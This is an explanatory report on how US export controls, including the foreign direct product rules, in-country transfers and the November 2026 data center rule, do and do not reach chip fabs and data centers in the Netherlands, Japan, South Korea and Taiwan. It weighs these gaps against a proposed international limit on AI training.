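# What US export controls leave uncovered in allied chip factories and data centers

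## Export controls, treaties and the four chip-making allies

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge can go to which foreign buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Much of that effort depends on allies, because most of the machines and chips come from factories in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These four allies also have their own data centers. An international agreement to limit AI would have to take effect in places where US officials have no general power to give orders.

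Suppose that Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the training of AI models, and that a Korean firm then trained a model above the limit, in Korea, on chips it already owned. The United States would have no shipment to block, and the agreement would bind only the two states that made it. Korean law would bind the firm if Korea had a law limiting such training. US law might also apply to some extent, depending on technical details of the US regulations, although people often say that export controls stop at the border.

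### Controlling an item and controlling an activity

An export license is a government's permission to export particular goods to a particular buyer for a particular use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides on licenses for commercial goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS also writes and enforces the rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A seller looks up its product on a long list, checks whether the destination, buyer or intended use requires a license, and applies if so. BIS can approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on resale.

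Lawyers call a product "subject to the EAR" if US export law applies to it, but many such products need no license for most buyers. Under the foreign direct product rule, some foreign-made goods are also subject to the EAR because their makers used US technology, software or equipment.

US export controls apply to "items", which in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's online edition of the list as it stood in August 2026, are commodities, software or technology. A license requirement applies when an item leaves the United States (an export), moves from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or changes hands or purpose within one foreign country (an in-country transfer). A training run is an activity that a firm carries out with equipment it has, not an export, reexport or transfer. A law that controls an activity applies to whoever carries it out, however they got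 the equipment. A speed limit, for example, applies to every driver, whereas a license to import fast cars applies only to importers.

US rules blur this distinction in several places, some of which could affect the Korean firm. Under the rules on in-country transfers, if a firm buys chips for one purpose and later uses them for another, that change of end use may count as a transfer that needs a license, even if the chips never leave the building. The list's entry for the most powerful AI chips requires a license for sending them "to or within any destination worldwide". BIS extended the entry worldwide in a January 2025 rule aimed at large clusters of AI chips. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the wording was still in the code in August 2026.

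Another kind of control, the end-use control, requires a license depending on what the buyer will do with an item, whatever the destination. It comes closer to regulating an activity, but it applies only if the transaction includes a controlled chip, program or piece of know-how.

A few provisions do govern conduct directly, mainly that of Americans. The regulations, as republished on the US trade rules website CustomsMobile, include a procedure for licensing certain "support" activities by "U.S. persons", a category that covers US citizens wherever they work. That provision might apply to an American engineer at the Korean firm, but her Korean colleagues would not be U.S. persons merely because they worked with her.

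### The chips and the countries that make them

An AI chip is a processor built mainly to train or run AI models. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is the usual unit of comparison. A fab is a factory that makes chips, and a foundry is a fab that makes chips that other firms design. US companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips but rely on foreign suppliers to make them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that has proposed an international halt to the most advanced AI development, describes the supply chain as extremely narrow and very hard for an outsider to copy.

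The Dutch firm ASML builds all of the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that coat wafers with a light-sensitive film and develop it, and other Japanese firms supply most of the chemicals for the film. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, together with the American firm Micron, dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the processors.

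Each of the four allies is a host state, meaning a country where a fab, toolmaker or data center operates. The term includes Taiwan, although its statehood is disputed.

Regulators need a way to say which chips are powerful enough to matter. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can in theory complete each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length cancels that gain, so a manufacturer cannot change a chip's rating by quoting its speed at a different precision. If a chip has several processing units, their figures are added together.

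eCFR gives a worked example. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, one of the thresholds for the strictest category, if it performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, without the shortcut called sparsity, which skips zeros and which the US formula leaves out. Since that figure already counts each multiply-and-add step twice, the calculation is 1,979 × 8, or a TPP of about 15,800. That is more than three times the threshold. License applicants must also add up the TPP of all the chips in an order, so BIS has a running measure of the computing power that it is approving.

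TPP describes how fast a chip can work. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers used to train the model, measured in FLOP. One proposal, discussed below, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 working at half its top 8-bit speed would take about 32 years to reach that limit, and a thousand would take about 12 days. A license officer who approves the sale of a thousand chips can therefore work out how quickly the buyer could reach the limit. The officer can't tell from TPP whether the buyer will train a new model or spend years answering customers' questions with an old one, because the same chips, with the same rating, can do both. Enforcing a limit in FLOP would require someone to monitor, or at least control, how the chips are used after delivery.

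### Why two governments are not enough

Talks between the United States and China have made the question practical. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that they had held the first session by late September. At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described a summit without major breakthroughs.

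When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump spoke out the same day against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Neither summit produced an announced limit on chips or training, and the four host states are not part of the dialogue.

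A limit that bound only the United States and China would probably not last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the two countries stopped without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would overtake them, likely within a couple of years. Their proposal, which contains the 10²⁴ FLOP ban, comes from the MIRI team, and no government backs it. They expect nearly all other states to join a coalition led by the two powers, because those states worry about the risks, want benefits such as access to computing infrastructure, or are pressured by economic sanctions.

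That forecast is less secure for the four host states than for most countries. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stay outside the coalition, which is a serious threat to a country that buys both. But the Netherlands and Taiwan supply some of what the coalition would withhold. They depend heavily on American technology and protection, so Washington has other ways to press them, but the coalition could hardly run its own chip controls without their help.

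### How a state comes to be bound

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually in two steps. First, a representative signs the text to show that the government accepts the wording and intends to seek ratification. The state then ratifies the treaty by formally declaring that it will be bound, usually after its parliament or another body has given the approval required by the national constitution. The obligations begin only when the treaty enters into force. The text specifies when this happens, often by requiring a minimum number of ratifications.

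These steps can be decades apart. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and more than 180 states have signed it. But it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, never have. It is therefore still not in force, even for Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which ratified it in the 1990s. Requiring all of the chip-making countries to ratify an AI agreement before it enters into force would give each of them a veto, while dropping that requirement would risk the agreement starting without one of them.

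The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules on these matters. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third State", meaning a state that is not a party to it, unless that state consents. For obligations, Article 35 also requires that the parties intend to place the duty on the third state and that the third state accept it expressly and in writing, so Korea could not become bound merely by failing to object. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. That makes little difference here because the rule in Article 34 is also customary international law, which binds states through their settled practice, and is one of the least disputed rules of international law.

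Article 11 of the Convention allows a state to consent to a treaty by ratification, signature alone, an exchange of documents, or accession, which is how a state joins a treaty that others have negotiated. Taiwan fits none of these procedures well. China claims it as Chinese territory, and neither the United States nor the other three host states recognize it as a state, so most treaties are closed to it. China might say that its own ratification covered Taiwan, but China does not govern TSMC.

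Even if the Korean government consented to a treaty of this kind, it would also need a basis in Korean law for telling the firm what it may train, because the treaty would place duties on governments, not firms.

### The claim to be tested

An AI agreement might contain any of these obligations:

- A compute cap limits how much AI computing power a country, firm or site may hold or run.
- A training limit bans training runs above a set number of FLOP, or makes them subject to approval.
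- Declarations require owners or governments to report their chips, data centers and large training runs.
- Production monitoring counts new chips as they leave the factories, so that none disappears unrecorded.
- Inspections let outside officials enter fabs and data centers to check what the owners have reported.

Scher and colleagues propose a very low cap of 16 H100s, or the equivalent, on what anyone may keep outside monitored facilities. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

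The claim is that the United States can secure such obligations inside an allied country only if that country ratifies the agreement. This seems to follow from the two bodies of law above. Export licenses deal with items in transit, while most of these obligations concern what happens at a fixed site, and Article 34 prevents a US–China treaty from imposing obligations on Korea.

There are two reasons to doubt that a treaty is necessary. First, the United States claims legal authority over some transfers and changes of use inside foreign countries, and BIS can attach conditions, including reporting duties, to the licenses that foreign buyers need. A firm that wants next year's chips may accept those conditions without a treaty requiring it to. Second, host governments can act without a treaty. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan each tightened their own export rules on chipmaking machines after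 talks with Washington, and neither had to ratify anything. If host governments could do the same for data centers, they would still have to agree to act, but they would not need to ratify a treaty.

The answer may also differ by obligation. A license condition could probably require a firm to report its chips, at least those that still need a license. The training limit is harder to impose this way, because the Korean firm already owns its chips and may never have needed a US license to buy them. Inspections are harder still, because US officials have no right to enter a Korean data center without Korea's permission.

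## How US law covers a chip made and sold abroad

Part 734 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determines which goods US export law covers. A seller checks, in order, where the item comes from, how much controlled American content it contains, whether American technology or equipment produced it, and where and to whom it is going. An item that meets one of these tests is subject to the EAR. The seller must then determine whether the transaction needs a license, and often it does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the text of Part 734 as it stood in April 2026, includes a paragraph telling readers not to confuse the two questions.

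US law now covers almost every advanced AI chip in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but ordinary sales of those chips within each country need no US license.

### American origin and American content

US export law covers every item in the United States, including goods in transit between two foreign countries. It also covers all US-origin items "wherever located". If a California company built an etching machine and sold it to a Japanese fab ten years ago, the machine is still subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and would remain so if the fab sold it to a neighbor.

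Most AI chips do not qualify in this way. When TSMC makes a processor in Taiwan from Nvidia's design, the processor is foreign-produced, even though Nvidia is an American company.

A foreign-made item can still come under US law because of the American parts inside it. The "de minimis" rule sets the share of controlled US content that a foreign product may contain before this happens. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned ones, such as Iran and North Korea. The calculation is:

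US share (%) = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made product × 100

Both values are fair market prices. "Controlled" content means only the American parts that would need a US license to be shipped on their own to the product's destination, so a machine's US share can vary by destination. Suppose a Japanese company builds a $10 million machine with $3 million of American parts that need a license for China but not for the Netherlands. The US share is 30 percent for a sale to China, which is over the threshold, and zero for a sale to the Netherlands. If the parts were worth $2 million, the share for China would be 20 percent, and US export rules would normally not cover the machine.

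For some chipmaking machines, however, there is no minimum share. If a listed machine is going to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, a single controlled American chip inside it can bring the whole machine under the EAR. Another exception removes the minimum for certain lithography machines meant for advanced chip production, unless the country that first exported the machine controls that equipment itself. Japan has controlled it since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024, so this exception no longer applies to machines they export.

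The de minimis rule also has a large gap, because it does not count the technology and source code used to design or make a product as US content. A chip laid out with American software and made on American machines might therefore have a US share of zero.

### Products of American technology and machines

The foreign direct product rules fill that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's table of all the rules, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), defines a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or software. A foreign-made item can qualify if its maker used listed US technology or software directly to produce it. It can also qualify if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

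A single machine in a fab can be enough to meet the plant test. Suppose an American toolmaker uses controlled US technology to build a machine that deposits thin films on wafers, which makes the machine a direct product of that technology. If a Taiwanese fab installs the machine and cannot make its chips without it, the machine is a major component of the plant. Every chip from that production line then meets the test, no matter who designed it or how many of the other machines are Dutch or Japanese. Advanced fabs everywhere use machines from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so in practice nearly all of their output meets this part of the test.

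That alone does not make a chip subject to the EAR. Each rule also has its own list of products, and most apply only to certain destinations, buyers or uses. The table from December 2024 lists twelve rules, several of which concern Russia, Iran, spacecraft or military goods. Those that matter most for AI chips and chipmaking tools are:

| Rule | Foreign-made goods | Destination, buyer or use |
|---|---|---|
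| Advanced computing, § 734.9(h) | AI chips, computers containing them, and technology for developing or producing them | Anywhere in the world |
| Entity List, footnotes 1 and 4, § 734.9(e) | Any product of the listed US technology, software or equipment | Transactions involving a firm with the footnote, in any country |
| Entity List, footnote 5, § 734.9(e) | Many kinds of chipmaking equipment | Firms with the footnote, and advanced chip factories in Macau or arms-embargoed countries |
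| Supercomputer, § 734.9(i) | Any product of the listed US technology, software or equipment | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| Chipmaking equipment, § 734.9(k) | A narrower list of advanced machines | Macau and arms-embargoed countries |

The Entity List names foreign companies and other organizations that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Its footnotes mark firms that face broader rules. The best known of these firms is Huawei, which is in footnote 1. If a footnote 1 firm bought ordinary processors from Samsung for an office in Seoul, US law would cover the sale even though the processors never left Korea.

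In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List rules to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change in November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. Until then, a subsidiary in a host state does not come under an Entity List footnote merely because a listed firm owns it.

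### The advanced-computing rule

Paragraph (h) of § 734.9 brings most AI chips in allied countries under US law. To meet its production test, a chip must be the product of technology, software or equipment connected with any of more than two dozen entries on the control list, covering electronics, computing, telecommunications and encryption. The chip must also be powerful enough to fall in the control list's AI chip category, or belong to a related category for chips and computers that meet the same performance thresholds.

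The last condition concerns the destination, and it excludes nothing because any location in the world qualifies. The April 2026 text requires "knowledge" that the item is "destined to any location worldwide", or that someone will build it into a listed part, computer or other equipment with such a destination.

In the November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, paragraph (h) still applied mainly to chips bound for countries that the United States regards as security risks, or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The rule did not cover a chip that TSMC sold to a Taiwanese buyer with no such parent.

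The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the scope in January 2025 with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), the rule made two separate changes. It extended paragraph (h) to foreign-made chips regardless of destination, and it required a license for advanced chips worldwide. Because the first change concerned jurisdiction and the second concerned licensing, BIS could remove either and keep the other.

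The Bureau of Industry and Security appears to have kept the worldwide scope of paragraph (h) in its rule of November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule rescinds the worldwide license requirement "and other regulatory changes" made by the AI Diffusion Rule, and those changes could include the wider scope of paragraph (h). But the new rule kept that scope, according to a law firm's analysis published the same day, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

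The rest of the rule supports that reading. It includes a new control on chips in data centers "wherever located" that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS can require a license only for items already subject to the EAR. If the 2024 wording had been back in force, a Taiwanese-made chip in a Japanese company's data center would often have been outside US jurisdiction, so the new control would not have applied to it.

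In April 2026, the model certificate that BIS offers suppliers for telling customers when an item would be subject to the EAR still described the older, narrower set of destinations. A company that relied on this wording could wrongly conclude that US law did not cover a domestic sale in Korea.

### When a covered chip needs a license

As the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) clarified, whether a foreign direct product needs a license depends on its classification, destination, end user and end use. For advanced AI chips, the main triggers since November 19, 2026 are:

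- The chip is going to, or changing hands within, a country in one of the groups that the United States treats as a security, missile or arms-embargo concern.
- It is going to, or changing hands within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements.
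- The buyer has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer itself operates.
- The buyer or the intended use is subject to some other restriction, such as the Entity List or the new data center control.

None of the four host states is on the country lists, so most sales there need no license even though the chips are subject to the EAR. When one of the triggers is present, a license exception may still remove the need for a license.

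BIS could change this quickly. Under the November rule, the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the group of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS can also notify an individual company that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and need a license. An official can give that notice orally if written notice follows within two working days. Washington could therefore require a license for AI chip sales inside Korea without a treaty or a new act of Congress, though it would need Korean companies to comply and might anger the Korean government.

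For now, the lack of a license requirement also weakens one alternative to a treaty, which is attaching conditions to export licenses. Those conditions don't apply to an allied buyer that needs no license.

### Transfers inside one country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the US government to regulate in-country transfers as well as exports and reexports, so export controls are not limited to cross-border shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines such a transfer as a change in an item's "end use or end user" within the same foreign country. The definition's only exception covers certain exchanges of technology or software among people who are not "foreign persons", such as those between two Americans in Tokyo.

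For example, if one Malaysian company sells advanced AI chips to another, the seller now generally needs a US license, even if the two companies share a building. The same sale in Korea generally doesn't need one. In both countries the chips are subject to the EAR and the sale is a transfer, but BIS has put Malaysia on its list and not Korea.

A change of end use is harder to identify than a sale. The definition sets no minimum size for a change and no standard for how specifically a use must be described. If a company's chips are described as being for "running AI models", moving them from one model to another is not a change of end use, but if they are described as being for "answering customers' questions with a finished model", training a new model would look like a different use.

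Under the November 2026 rule, if a data center begins supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a license, even if the chips keep the same owner and stay in the same racks. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a holder that had no part in the original export. But the rule identifies the change by who receives the computing power and how much, so it does not settle whether every switch from one kind of AI work to another is a change of end use.

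### Four transactions

Suppose TSMC makes an advanced AI chip in Taiwan and sells it to a Taiwanese cloud company. The chip may contain few American parts, but it is powerful enough for the control list and comes from a fab that depends on American machines, so it is subject to the EAR under paragraph (h). The delivery is a transfer because the chip gets a new end user within Taiwan. A note to paragraph (h) refers to fabs that "transfer (in-country)" advanced chips, so BIS plainly regards a foundry's domestic deliveries as possible transfers.

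The sale needs no license today if the cloud company has no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country and no other restriction applies, but TSMC still has to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for foundries, which must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centers unless they can show otherwise. For an ordinary Taiwanese customer, this presumption affects the chip's classification but does not create a license requirement.

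A Korean company might design an AI chip, have Samsung make it in Korea and sell it to a Korean customer. No American company takes part, but the chip is still subject to the EAR because Samsung's fab uses American equipment. The chip is transferred at least twice, first when Samsung delivers it to the designer and again when the designer sells it. Sending the design files to Samsung could also be a transfer of controlled technology if the designer created them with listed American software, because paragraph (h) covers technology for producing AI chips.

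None of these steps currently needs a license, provided that the companies and the intended use are unrestricted. Whether paragraph (h) covers a chip depends on the chip's power as well as the equipment that made it. It would not cover a modest processor for a washing machine, even if Samsung made it on the same production line.

The third example may not be a transaction. A Japanese company owns several thousand Taiwanese-made AI chips that it has used for inference (running finished models to answer requests), and it now wants to use them to train a new model. Paragraph (h) covers the chips. Some may date from before 2025, when the rule did not cover a sale to an ordinary Japanese buyer, but it probably covers them now if a new transfer occurs. BIS's model certificate describes the country scope of several similar rules as including goods "transferred within" a country, which suggests that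 an item's status can change after delivery.

Whether a transfer occurs is uncertain. The owner is the same, so the answer depends on whether training is a different end use from inference. The company has a good argument that the end use has not changed if it bought the chips for general AI work, but a weaker one if its purchase documents specified inference only. For now the company does not need to settle the question, because a transfer in Japan would need a license only if the training served a restricted customer or purpose, such as a Chinese company above the data center threshold or a weapons program.

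The Dutch toolmaker, by contrast, builds a lithography machine in the Netherlands and installs it in a Dutch laboratory. The machine is not of US origin. It may contain valuable American parts, but the de minimis share counts only parts that would need a license to go to the Netherlands, and most would not. The foreign direct product rules for chipmaking machines do not apply either. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that BIS created those rules in December 2024 for sales involving certain Entity List firms or going to Macau and arms-embargoed countries.

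So the Dutch machine is normally not subject to the EAR. The laboratory becomes its end user, which would fit the definition of a transfer, but that definition covers only items under US jurisdiction, so no US license is needed. American spare parts or software that arrive separately are still subject to the EAR, though they may not need a license either. If the laboratory later wanted to send the machine to China, the American content and production rules could bring the whole machine under US law. Until then, the United States has less authority over a Dutch machine in the Netherlands than over a Taiwanese chip in the same building.

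### Making, owning and running a chip

Making an AI chip is not an export, a reexport or a transfer. The equipment in TSMC's fab helps determine whether the finished chip is subject to the EAR, but TSMC needs no export license to process its own wafers and store the chips in its own warehouse. BIS could refuse licenses for new American machines and spare parts, which would eventually restrict production. Part 734 does not limit how many chips a fab may make in a month or require the fab to count them.

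The test does not cover ownership, for the same reason. A Korean company that lawfully holds 100,000 AI chips does not need a license to keep them. It may need one to sell them to a restricted buyer, but Part 734 does not limit how many it may accumulate.

Running a chip is also outside the test as long as its use remains permitted and unchanged. There are exceptions for unlawful conduct. A separate general prohibition forbids people to use or store an item if they know that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it, and BIS can issue orders that bar particular people, including foreigners, from certain activities.

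BIS can also restrict the use of hardware after delivery if the supplier stays involved. Some hardware works only with a software key that the supplier must renew, and the regulations control the key at the same level as the hardware. If BIS imposes a license requirement after the hardware arrives, the requirement also covers later keys. A company that owns such hardware outright could then need a US license to keep it running.

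Until November 2026, the regulations also contained a foreign direct product rule for AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The rule treated the chips as equipment in a plant and the weights as the plant's product, so US law could cover certain models that foreign companies trained abroad. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced the weights provision, and the November rule removed the weights category. The license requirement had applied to sending or transferring the weights and did not limit training.

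The Korean firm can therefore train a model above an agreed limit without a US license if it already owns the chips, bought them for training, and serves no restricted customer or purpose. The chips stay with the same owner, and the transfer test does not depend on how many FLOP a training run uses. A company that trained one model with 10²³ FLOP and the next with 10²⁵ could reasonably describe both as the same end use.

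## US rules on foreign data centers and chip foundries

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about its rules, concluding that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR. BIS took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

When a customer in Shanghai rents processors in Osaka, the customer sends data and instructions and receives results, but the chips stay in Osaka, so no controlled item leaves Japan. BIS reasoned similarly about software. Wiley explains that a company could host a program on a US server and let foreigners use it remotely, provided that they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

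The opinion mattered much more after October 2022, when the United States began blocking sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that could not buy 10,000 chips could rent them from a Japanese data center, and the owner needed no US license to serve it. BIS has since tried to close this gap by regulating the hardware. Its rules make the supply of chips, and some later changes in their use, depend on what the data center does, but they do not declare that renting out a chip is an export.

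### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licenses worldwide but relaxed the requirement for countries the US government trusted. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's review, describes three tiers of countries. The first was exempt, the second could expect approval, and the third, which included China, could expect refusal.

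The first tier was the United States and 18 favored places, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies there could receive the most powerful chips under a license exception, which allows a shipment without an individual license under set conditions. Above a TPP of 253,000,000, or about 16,000 H100s, those conditions included a certification. This threshold did not limit how many chips a company in a favored place could own.

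BIS planned to limit most second-tier countries to an allocation of about 790 million TPP, or some 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. This limit came closer to a national compute cap than any other US rule, but it counted chips shipped under license rather than chips held, and it would not have applied to any of the four host states.

For companies in the host states, the main restriction was on building abroad. A data center operator headquartered in a favored place could apply to become a "universal validated end user". Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes this status as a single authorization to build data centers around the world, which would have spared the operator a separate license for each site. The operator had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the favored places and could put no more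 than 7 percent in any one country outside them. A Korean operator with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could therefore have placed up to 25,000 outside the favored places in total, including up to 7,000 in Malaysia.

These limits would have governed where a foreign company placed its own equipment, including chips it already had. But they would have covered only operators that applied for the status, and they would not have restricted what an operator trained on its chips. An operator that kept all its chips in Korea would have had no reason to apply.

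Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS decided that month not to enforce it, amid objections from industry and US allies, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

### A withdrawn draft and a clarification

The Commerce Department drafted another worldwide system in early 2026 and withdrew it that March. The draft sorted purchases by the number of Nvidia GB300 chips, a successor to the H100. Nvidia rates each GB300 processor at about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 60,000, nearly four times that of an H100.

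Purchases of up to about 1,000 GB300s (equivalent to 3,800 H100s) would have gone through a fairly simple review. Buyers of larger clusters could have faced conditions such as site visits by US officials. Above about 200,000 GB300s (equivalent to about 760,000 H100s), the host government would have had to give security assurances.

The top tier matters to whether the United States needs an ally's consent, because for the largest data centers the drafters wanted commitments from the government with authority over the site as well as from the buyer. The government's commitments would have been conditions for obtaining chips rather than treaty obligations, so a government that wanted no more American-controlled chips could have declined to make them.

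After the withdrawal, the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the code unenforced, and companies were unsure which rules applied. BIS addressed part of the confusion in guidance in May 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that exporters should not treat the non-enforcement policy as a "blanket safe harbor". They still needed a license to supply any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. An exporter therefore could not freely sell AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo.

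Beijing criticized the guidance, but lawyers regarded it more as a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* Under the guidance, genuine data center operators that already had the chips and otherwise complied with the EAR temporarily did not have to stop using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The Tokyo subsidiary's other option, renting chips from a Japanese owner, remained open until November.

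### Renting to Chinese companies under § 744.24

BIS put an interim final rule into effect on November 19, 2026. Such a rule applies immediately, but the agency still takes comments and may revise it. The comment period runs to January 19, 2027. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules used "AI", because a presidential order changed the term.

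Its main addition is § 744.24 of the EAR, an end-use control. A supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. China is the main target, and the examples below use Chinese customers.

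"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. Under the rule, chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centers must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A Taiwanese company selling servers to a data center in Osaka therefore has to find out whom the data center will serve, even though Japan is not a restricted destination.

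The control still applies when the chips are inside a foreign product. Morrison Foerster explains that a seller cannot use the de minimis rule, which normally exempts foreign products with little controlled American content, once someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use. The control covers AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

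#### The threshold

The license requirement starts when the Chinese companies' access exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. In H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The same threshold equals 200 GB300s. Nvidia sells these in racks of 72, so a data center that rented three full racks to a Chinese company would exceed the threshold. BIS has set it far below the size of the largest AI data centers, which hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

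Suppose a Japanese operator has 20,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese game developer. The developer then has access to about 7,900,000 TPP, which is below the threshold. If it rents another 300, the total rises to about 12,700,000 TPP and the license requirement applies. The other 19,200 chips do not count as long as the operator uses them itself or rents them to Japanese customers.

The operator cannot avoid the threshold by putting the extra 300 chips in a second building if the two sites work as one. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. Many cloud companies run their sites this way. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from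 the rest, and it expects the counting method to be a major subject of comments.

It is unclear whether a data center must count the access of unrelated Chinese customers together. Wiley describes the threshold in terms of computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If two Chinese customers each rent 500 H100s, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do.

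The threshold still allows large training runs. A Chinese customer with 757 H100s, just below the threshold, could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 15 days with the chips running at half their top 8-bit speed. The customer could exceed that limit without its landlord needing a US license, so the control would not enforce a training limit even against the Chinese companies it targets.

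#### Later changes of use

If a data center takes on large Chinese customers after buying its chips, the rule treats this as an in-country transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, to obtain the license. An operator in Korea that bought its chips from a Korean dealer and has never dealt with an American company could therefore have to apply to Washington before signing a contract with such a customer.

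BIS will consider license applications case by case rather than presuming refusal. This gives it considerable influence over allied operators that want Chinese revenue, because it can attach conditions to their licenses. They may accept reporting duties that US law could not otherwise impose on them. An operator that forgoes Chinese customers has no license to apply for, so BIS cannot impose conditions on it this way.

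#### Recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Japan to recommend shoes without the data center operator needing a license, but the operator would need one if the retailer rented the same chips to train a language model.

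Under this exemption, US law treats some kinds of AI work differently from others, even on identical chips in the same building. An operator relying on it needs a way to know what its customer is running, because a customer with access to 2,000 chips can switch from one kind of work to the other without moving any equipment. Any agreement that restricted training but allowed other uses would face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

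### Data centers that already served Chinese companies

Under § 744.24, data centers that had large Chinese customers before the rule existed must obtain a license to continue serving them within 90 days of November 19, 2026 (by February 17, 2027). Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

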